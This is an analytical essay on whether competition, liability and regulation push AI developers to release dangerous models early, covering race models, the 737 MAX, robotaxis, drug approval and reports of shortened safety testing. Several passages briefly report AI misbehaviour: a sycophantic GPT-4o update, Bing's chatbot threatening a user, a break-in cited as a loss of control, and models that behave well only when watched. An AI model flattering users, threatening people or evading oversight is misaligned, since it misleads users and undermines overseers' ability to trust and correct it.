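A dangerous system can come into use even if no company is racing or chasing profit. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take an action that affects the whole group, and each judges the action independently and sometimes makes a mistake. A harmful action goes ahead if even one person mistakes it for a good one.

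Carlsmith also pointed out that the risk grows with the number of people who can act. If each of N developers has a probability p of misjudging a dangerous system as safe and deploying it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five developers and a p of 10%, that chance is 41%.

In this example, no developer would deploy the system if it knew the system was dangerous, so claim (c), that the losses from waiting outweigh known danger, is false of all of them. Making a disaster more expensive would help only if it led developers to check more carefully or demand stronger evidence before launching.

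The calculation assumes that the developers' errors are independent. This is doubtful, since they use similar training methods and tests, hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers. If their errors were perfectly correlated, they would all be right or all be wrong. The chance that any of them deployed the dangerous system would be only 10%, but if one deployed it, all five would.

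Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fault escapes every developer's tests, and that otherwise each developer makes independent mistakes often enough to bring its total chance of error to 10%. The chance that at least one developer deploys the system is then about 28%.

The chance that all five developers deploy the system is about 5% when their errors are correlated in this way, compared with 0.001% when the errors are independent. Correlation therefore makes a single reckless launch less likely but a failure across the whole industry much more likely. It also makes agreement among developers weaker evidence that a system is safe.

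Once one developer has deployed a system, others may fall behind if they wait, and they may take the launch as a sign that the technology is safe. A single misjudgement could then lead to several more deployments, which the 41% figure doesn't include.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this situation be more cautious than their own judgement suggests. They could share their evidence, follow a majority vote, or act only if the benefits look especially large. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only when the apparent benefit is at least as large as the typical error in their estimates. A developer whose competitors have all held back a similar system should at least ask what those competitors know.

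Bostrom and colleagues admit that the advice would have required Galileo to keep quiet about the Earth's movement round the Sun, because most authorities disagreed with him. Their best reply is that people in the past may have been too reluctant to defy authority for other reasons, in which case the curse partly corrected for that reluctance. This seems less likely to apply to AI companies, because investors tend to reward them for doing something first.

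The same arithmetic makes it hard to agree on a pause. If a pause needs all five developers to take part, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, it has a 41% chance of failing.

### Can competitors agree to wait?

Companies are more likely to cooperate than the simplest race models suggest. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety, but they could often solve the problem together. Cooperation is easier when companies trust one another, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, and lose a lot if nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only one to cooperate, and gains little by being the only one to cheat.

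In the table of launch decisions, when an early firm keeps 80% of the market, a firm earns more by launching even if it trusts its rival to wait. At 70%, trust can lead both firms to wait. At 60%, they don't need an agreement to wait. Reducing the advantage of going first may therefore do more to prevent early releases than urging companies to trust one another.

The lead in AI now changes hands too often for this to look like a race for a single permanent prize. But a company that expects AI to speed up its own research may think the next lead will last, and it will act on that expectation. Companies could make the prize smaller by promising in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, such a promise would reduce how much a company stands to lose if a competitor wins the race.

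Companies also make launch decisions repeatedly. In the example with an 80% share, suppose the two firms face the same choice with each new generation of products, and each can see what the other did last time. They agree to wait, but if either breaks the agreement, both launch early from then on. Cheating earns a firm an extra $3.5 million once and costs it $5 million in every later generation. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if each firm values the next generation's profits at least two-fifths as much as the present one's. A company that releases several models a year would easily meet this condition, unless it expected one launch to settle the competition.

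*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is the best strategy whatever an opponent does. It argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too, and that people may overestimate the benefits of winning. The first point matters only if the opponent can see what happens and react to it, so the timing of decisions is important.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The more the leading firm's technology outpaces safety research, the greater the danger of a disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms may still hold back, even though they care only about their own profits.

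When the danger is low, the firms always race. When it is high, racing no longer makes sense for them, and a leading firm will stop at some point and wait for safety research or its rival to catch up. When the danger is in between, they may race or hold back. Holding back becomes easier if safety research moves faster or the firms care more about the future.

Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, but safety research advances only half as fast as the firms could. Keeping pace with safety research would cut that growth to 10%, so racing together is more profitable unless the danger is equivalent to a disaster rate of at least about 10% a year. Firms that thought the rate was 2% would race, although a 2% chance of catastrophe every year might be unacceptable to everyone else.

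Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are less hopeful, since the firms in their model can keep racing when the danger is high. The difference probably comes from the number of firms and their ability to respond. If there are only two firms, the leader can reduce the danger by stopping, at least until the other catches up, but one firm's pause achieves less when there are many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues still think a firm's believable commitment to go slowly would lead its competitors to slow down. Gan finds that competitors would slow down only partly, and that with a different kind of prize they might not slow down at all.

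A commitment is believable only if others can check it. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's abilities can make a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to take risks. But Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden abilities make cooperation harder. In their model, a firm that discovers its rival has sped up can speed up too, and this threat helps keep both slow.

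Knowing about a rival's promises and precautions is therefore likely to be more useful than knowing only how close it is to winning. Companies often keep their newest models to themselves for some time before release. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer period of secrecy lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can react, which makes breaking an agreement more tempting.

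## Do accidents, courts and customers punish unsafe products enough?

Companies that sell dangerous products often face heavy penalties, but in aviation and self-driving cars the heaviest came only after someone had died or been seriously injured. Drug companies, by contrast, need a regulator's permission before they can sell. AI developers mostly face penalties after the harm has happened. Such penalties work badly when the damage appears late or exceeds what any company can pay, and arguments about AI catastrophe involve both kinds of damage.

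### The case for expecting caution

Even a developer that cares only about profit has a reason to test for longer, because an unsafe product could lose it customers and lead to lawsuits and stricter laws. Anyone who thinks these penalties are already large has a good reason to reject claim (c), that the cost of waiting outweighs known danger.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, is the best-known version of this view. They compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to be large but gradual. Companies first have to turn a model into useful products, then people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Each step takes time, however capable the model is.

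Adoption should be especially slow where mistakes have serious consequences. Malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices all discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot, an example the newsletter AI as Normal Technology gave in September 2025. In a 2024 survey, about 12% of American doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on diagnoses, up from 11% a year earlier.

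According to a reading group's summary, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan think markets can reward safety in aviation and self-driving cars, where it is clear who caused the harm and who must pay. They don't claim that markets always do this, and they give social media as an example of what happens when responsibility is unclear. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions", so he is relying on governments as well as customers.

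Much of this argument is about the people who use AI. A hospital that takes three years to adopt a model limits the harm the model can do there, but gives the developer little reason to delay its release. The newsletter itself points out that developers can now release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Most of them may ignore it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

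Kapoor and Narayanan also think that developers can keep AI systems under control without first solving alignment, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that control is harder in practice than they expected. Customers could not have prevented the break-in by being more careful.

They have since qualified their view in a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They write that slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, who don't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. They expect AI-assisted hacking to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. But they still oppose strict limits on what companies can release, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They would rather pay for better defences, though they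 accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

On this view, a delay of a few months has some value if defenders use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading led the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. Carlsmith uses the crashes, which he misdates to 2017, to show how expensive a safety failure can be. He puts the direct cost at about $20 billion, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

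Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to be careful. With $20 billion at stake, removing even a 1% chance of the crashes would have been worth $200 million. The fix would probably have cost much less before the plane entered service, because the plane already had a second sensor that the software could have checked.

But Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model, and it had promised airlines that their pilots could switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if regulators required it. The large penalty for a crash did not prevent the mistake, presumably because the people in charge thought a crash was very unlikely. Doubling the cost of a disaster makes little difference to a company that puts the probability of one near zero.

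The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had approved the plane before it carried passengers, but had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them only three days after the second crash, when several other countries had already done so, and kept them grounded for 20 months.

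Claim (c) seems to have been true of Boeing, and perhaps of the FAA, for the four months between the crashes. Both knew about the danger by then and preferred to fix the plane while it stayed in service.

Air travel is extremely safe, partly because investigators have spent decades finding out why planes crash and making airlines and manufacturers fix the causes. This approach works when the industry can survive each accident and correct what caused it. It would be much less useful against an AI failure from which people could not recover.

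### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving cars are better evidence that carelessness hurts companies. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the software was driving, and relied on a human operator to step in. The operator was looking at her phone.

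Uber stopped its tests, and Arizona's governor barred it from testing there. Uber resumed testing on a small scale that December and sold its self-driving business two years later. The courts played a smaller part. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

Settlements like this are common. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the vast majority of tort cases, which are lawsuits over harm, end in settlement or dismissal. A settlement can be expensive for the company, but other companies learn little from it about what the law requires.

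Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into trouble over a crash that killed no one. On 2 October 2023, another driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, and she was seriously injured. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, though it gave the cost of expansion and growing competition as reasons.

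California could act quickly because Cruise needed a permit to operate. Without the permit requirement, passengers could have kept booking rides while lawyers argued about who was to blame.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has a much better safety record and has become the largest American robotaxi service. Its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) estimates that they had 841 (82%) fewer crashes involving injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance.

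These are Waymo's own figures, but independent evidence is consistent with them. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, covered about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). However, Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

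Clubic adds that Waymo applies a 32% correction to the human injury figures because people don't report every minor crash. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 75%. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites some critics who say the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works, since many people drive older cars without it.

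Waymo has also paused a service that had not caused a known crash. In May 2026, it stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo crash linked to freeway construction in Phoenix, according to a local news report, *Data* (2026).

Waymo, the most careful of the three companies, is the one that survived. But it could also rely on a very rich parent company for many years before it had much revenue. A developer that has to impress investors every few months may not be able to copy Waymo's caution.

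Since 2021, self-driving companies have also had to report their crashes to the federal government. Waymo reported 797 in six months, as Infobae notes, but the rule counts any physical contact. These reports let regulators and researchers see small problems before they grow. But the head of the insurers' institute thinks the data are too poor to monitor a large expansion.

Even Waymo's record provides little evidence about the rarest accidents. American drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would cause only about three in the distance Waymo has covered, and a difference of a few deaths could easily be luck. An AI developer would find it much harder to show from experience that its systems will not cause a kind of disaster that has never happened.

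### Why drug companies don't skip trials

Drug companies also compete to be first, as Carlsmith noted, and can earn a great deal if they succeed. But they can't get ahead by skipping clinical trials, because regulators won't let them sell a new drug without evidence that it is safe and effective.

Thalidomide shows how much requiring approval before release can matter. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. More than 10,000 babies had severe birth defects before the company withdrew it in late 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence, and the drug did not go on sale. Some American babies still had birth defects because the manufacturer had given samples to doctors.

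Companies in both countries wanted to profit from thalidomide, and their customers could not see the danger. The main difference was that a regulator had the power to make the American company wait. Lawsuits and lost sales would have come too late, because the harm appeared only months after the mothers took the drug. However, regulators often gain this power late. The United States did not require companies to show that their drugs were safe until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people, and it tightened the rules in 1962 because of thalidomide.

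The COVID-19 vaccines help separate the effect of regulators from the effect of courts. American law largely protected their makers from lawsuits, a waiver that Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* lists among several others. The makers still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of people before release, because regulators required it. Strict tests don't always mean a long delay, and the makers finished these in less than a year, partly because governments paid them to start manufacturing before the results were in.

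AI would be harder to regulate in this way. Stanford Medicine (2025) points out that a developer can change a model every day, so the version being tested may be gone before the trial ends. The FDA reviews some medical AI, but a chatbot that offers mental health support can reach millions of people without any proof that it is safe. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise the rules that make doctors cautious, but those rules do not protect people who ask the chatbot directly.

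### When the harm is hard to see

Investigators can usually find out why a plane crashed, but in Christiano's story of gradual handover there may be no accident to investigate. AI would then resemble social media, the case where Kapoor and Narayanan accept that markets don't do enough.

Businesses can punish a developer for faults they notice, because many can switch to a rival quickly. But they will notice an agent that deletes their files much sooner than one that has learned to behave well only when someone is watching.

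Software companies have mostly avoided liability, but courts are now considering the first large group of lawsuits over AI models, including claims that chatbots contributed to suicides. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the best basis for such cases. A developer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan also argues that fear of lawsuits could lead developers to test less. A developer that finds a warning sign and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself, while one that never ran the test can say it didn't know. A court could decide that the developer should have run the test, but this is hard to prove when the technology is new and the developer knows it best. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some ways "perverse", and he wants regulators or neutral experts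 to check developers' work before harm occurs.

### When the harm is too large to pay for

A company is "judgment-proof" if it doesn't have enough money to compensate everyone it harms. Such a company has too little reason to be careful, because its losses stop when its money runs out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether AI developers would be judgment-proof if they owed about $20 billion, an amount insurers could cover.

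Anthropic, at least, now has enough cash to pay that much itself, so the threat of a $20 billion judgment should affect its decisions.

Even a very valuable company might be unable to pay for a disaster costing $1 trillion. Anthropic's shares were worth more than $2 trillion when it listed, but most of that value depends on future profits, which would probably vanish after such a disaster. In the testing example, if the company with $150 billion at stake had no other money, ordering it to pay the full $1 trillion would not make it test for longer.

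To get round this, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts make developers in effect pay in advance for a possible catastrophe. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that its developer could afford, and the accident was of a kind that could have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, a payment beyond the harm done.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault causes $10 million of damage 99 times out of 100 and a $1 trillion disaster once. If the developer can pay only $150 billion, $850 billion of the damage from the disaster would go unpaid. To make up for this, a jury would have to add about $8.6 billion to the damages in each of the 99 smaller cases. But if the jury thought the fault led to disaster only once in 1,000 times, it would add about $850 million.

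A tenfold difference in the award would thus depend on a probability that nobody knows. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that the awards would give developers only a vague idea of what to fix, and that such large awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil's approach also works only if smaller accidents happen first, because if the first serious failure is the catastrophe, no court will have had a chance to make the developer pay for the risk beforehand.

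Insurance could affect developers earlier, because they would pay for the risk when they released a model. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends the system used for nuclear power. Developers would have to buy insurance, and they would be liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a limit, even if they had taken reasonable care. Insurers would have their own money at stake, so they would monitor developers and push for better safeguards.

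The saving on a limited insurance policy might not justify a delay, though. Suppose an insurer covers $20 billion and charges exactly its expected loss. If three more months of testing cut the yearly chance of a claim from 3% to 1%, the premium would fall from $600 million to $200 million a year, but the delay would cost Anthropic about $2 billion, based on the earlier estimate of $1 billion in lost profit for six weeks. The insurer would have more influence if the law prohibited release without cover and the insurer refused to cover the model until the developer had done the tests.

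Insurers may not want to cover AI catastrophes. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insurers pulled back from uncertain risks in the 1980s, when American makers of vaccines, aircraft and many other products struggled to find affordable cover because nobody could predict what courts would award.

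*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* suggests that a government could insure the largest risks itself and charge careless developers more. But this proposal has the same limit as the others, because no government could compensate people for an existential catastrophe.

### What the law requires before release

The main laws on frontier AI in Europe, California and New York mostly require a developer to assess its models, publish its safety plans and report serious incidents. They don't require it to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, whereas a drug company must get approval before selling a drug.

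| Rule | Main duties for frontier developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model | $1 million per violation |
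| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls and outside audits | None, because it is voluntary |

The American fines are tiny compared with the profit Anthropic might lose by waiting six weeks, but the European fine could be large enough to matter. Its maximum depends on the developer's revenue in the previous year, so for a violation by Anthropic in 2026 it would be about $138 million. For a violation in 2027 it would be about $1.5 billion, if revenue in the last quarter of 2026 matches the quarter before. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost far more than a fine.

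It is less clear whether developers expect such penalties. The European duty to report incidents covers only those that count as "serious", and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the duty's scope is uncertain. In the United States, a federal order authorises the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*. Developers may therefore hope that those laws will not last.

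California's law probably affects release decisions most by making developers keep their own promises. If a developer promises in its safety framework not to release a model without certain safeguards, releasing one without them becomes illegal. But the developer writes the framework and can change the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

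## Have developers cut safety testing to release sooner?

At least one developer, OpenAI, has cut safety testing to release sooner. People who tested its models say they had about six months with GPT-4 in 2023 and only days with o3 in 2025. OpenAI replies that it now automates more of its testing. It is much harder to establish whether shorter testing has ever let a serious danger through, because developers seldom publish how long they tested a model or which tests they skipped.

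### From six months to one week

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer. Windows Central's *This is a recipe for disaster* reports that a person familiar with the work later said testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. A one-week test would probably have missed them. But GPT-4 was unusually new, and OpenAI had to invent many of its tests, so later models may well have needed less time.

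Microsoft released an early version of the same model to the public a month earlier, in its search engine Bing. Within days, the chatbot had threatened one user and urged a *New York Times* columnist to leave his wife, and both men published what it wrote. Microsoft said that long conversations confused the model and that the company had not fully foreseen this use. It limited each conversation to five questions. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later told the newspaper that Microsoft had tested the model on users in India before the two companies' joint safety board approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand.

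OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before a big Google event. Unnamed employees told the *Washington Post* that the safety team had to fit its tests into about a week, and that the company sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said, according to Windows Central. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

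### Days instead of months

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given its own staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, including o3, which reasons at length before it answers. The story relies on eight people familiar with the testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One of them, who knew the work on o3, said that OpenAI wanted the model out faster because there was more demand for it, and called this reckless. This account comes close to stating claim (b), that the developer loses something with each week it waits, and it comes from a person who saw the effect on the tests.

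This witness was anonymous. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, Kokotajlo spoke under his own name, but he had left OpenAI a year earlier, and he complained that no law makes companies tell the public what their models can do. Many outlets repeated the story without finding their own witnesses, so all the coverage counts as one piece of evidence. Within a week, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, gave the story some support by writing that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

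The newspaper's sources also complained about the tests themselves. OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous a model could become if someone trained it further on, say, material about viruses. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports the claim that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. A former employee also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", which are unfinished versions of a model, instead of the later version the public would get.

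OpenAI said that its checkpoints were almost identical to the finished models, that there is no standard requirement for the extra training, and that it documents its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The complaint about extra training seems the most serious, because a developer can make up for lost weeks by working faster but can only learn how a model behaves after further training by doing that training.

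### An update that users liked

Two weeks after that story, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, stoke their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the rollout. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account of what happened, provides evidence that releasing the update was a bad decision.

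Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time with each model and judge how it behaves, said that something felt slightly off. They didn't name flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it. Managers chose the users' approval over the testers' unease and launched, which OpenAI now calls "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over its human testers.

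OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or a rival in its account. It had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and holding one back for a few weeks would probably have done the company little harm. The episode is therefore poor evidence that waiting was harmful to OpenAI, but better evidence that commercial motives can distort a company's idea of a good model. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Cotra's imaginary company Magma has the same problem, because its graders reward a model for telling them what they already believe.

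The company promised to treat such problems as a reason to stop a launch, even when the figures look good. It also said it would test directly for flattery and sometimes let volunteers try a new version before release.

### Releases without a safety report

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran and the results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card 22 days later, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to report on significant new models. Google said the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

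Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI did not publish a model card for Grok 4 until six weeks later. Researchers at its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing the model without one, and their factual claims were correct. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not check this without the results.

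Anyone can check the dates, so these cases are better documented than the ones that depend on anonymous staff, but they are weaker evidence about the testing itself. A developer that releases a model without a safety report may have skipped the tests, or may have run them and not yet written them up. Some haste seems likely either way, since writing up finished tests takes little time compared with training a model. California's SB 53 has since required a report with each new frontier model.

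### When a rival moves first

At the start of December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 to strong reviews, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo that leaked. He told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects, such as advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and published safety results with it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the company had worked on the model for months and that the code red was not the reason for its release date.

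A rival's launch can evidently change a developer's priorities within weeks. But the memo, as the press reported it, was about products rather than safety tests, so it is weak evidence that anyone cut a test.

In July 2026, some outside testers complained more directly that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often have to share a single connection that limits how many requests they can make, so they can't fully use even that short time. Axios doesn't name these testers or the developers, and it includes no developer's response. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, openly attributed the problem to the fact that developers let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". This may also be why the others asked not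 to be named.

The most recent accusation came in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has yet tested these claims. A trial could bring out internal messages and test schedules, which would be much better evidence than anything now public.

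### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI rewrote its safety framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the *Financial Times* story and a day before it released o3. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to do four things:

- confirm that the risks have really changed
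- admit publicly that it is making an adjustment
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI presents the clause as a response to changes among its competitors. Fortune (2025) quoted critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI. The same revision removed persuasion from the framework, which therefore no longer required OpenAI to test whether a model could spread disinformation. The company said it would address disinformation through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse.

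The clause doesn't let OpenAI quietly match a careless rival, but it does let the least careful developer lower the others' safety standards. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival launches an equally capable model whose filters stop 40%. Criminals can now use the rival's model, so OpenAI might judge that lowering its own figure to 60% would add little to the total danger. A third developer with the same clause could then go down to 50%. Both would still be more protective than the careless rival, and each could truthfully say that its own change made little difference.

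### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The original 2023 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outran the company's safeguards, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such general promise.

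In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons: it often can't tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, the political climate has turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, a report by the research institute RAND described security against the most capable spy agencies as "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

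Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in some circumstances involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. The table compares the new commitments with the earlier ones.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
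| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until it matches them |
| A close competitor lacks strong safeguards | Pause, or use an exception to lower its own requirements | No commitment to delay |

Arguments about deployment pressure mostly concern the situation in the last row. Anthropic now promises to wait when it would lose little by waiting, but makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind.

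Anthropic argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because careless developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An invented example shows how this could be true. Four developers go ahead without strong safeguards, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. If one stops, the chance falls by 2 percentage points because its models no longer add to the danger, but rises by 3 because the others lose the benefit of its safety research. The chance is then 11%, so everyone is safer if that developer continues. If all four reason this way, they all continue and the chance stays at 10%, although it would be close to zero if they all stopped.

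On this reasoning, Anthropic could release a model it knew to be dangerous without putting profit first. It would still be accepting something very like claim (c), that the losses from waiting outweigh a known danger, though the losses would include influence over AI safety as well as sales. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this motive from an ordinary wish to keep up with competitors, and people inside the company might too.

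Critics have argued about how much Anthropic gave up. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research group GovAI, point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy had a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, and that the new version does not weaken any safeguard already in place. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they worry about it less than others do, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders took the promise more seriously and believe that Anthropic broke it.

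Williams and Freund also point out that the old promise gave a company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, if crossing it would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. One threshold in the old policy was the ability to do all the work of a junior AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Although Anthropic had said that Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold, it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

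In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. Its board must approve any report that justifies going ahead partly by pointing to what competitors are doing. The company sets the goals and mostly judges its own progress. It can still choose to pause, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026.

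### Could a shorter test be good enough?

OpenAI's defence of its shorter tests is reasonable up to a point. It says it can now improve a reasoning model often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs tests that can keep up. Software can put thousands of questions to a model in the time a person takes to ask a few. Anthropic has some evidence that automated testing works. It aimed to build an automated system at least as good as the hundreds of people it rewards for finding ways round its filters on chemical and biological weapons, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal in October, nearly three months early. However, Anthropic judged this itself, and the result covers only one kind of test.

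A company can also do more testing in less time by using more people. Ten testers working for six months do about 260 weeks of work, so doing the same amount in one week would take 260 testers, or software that replaced most of them. But automation helps most with questions that testers already know how to ask, and some discoveries take time because each one suggests where to look next. The testers who needed two months to find GPT-4's dangerous capabilities might not have found them in a week with eight times as many people.

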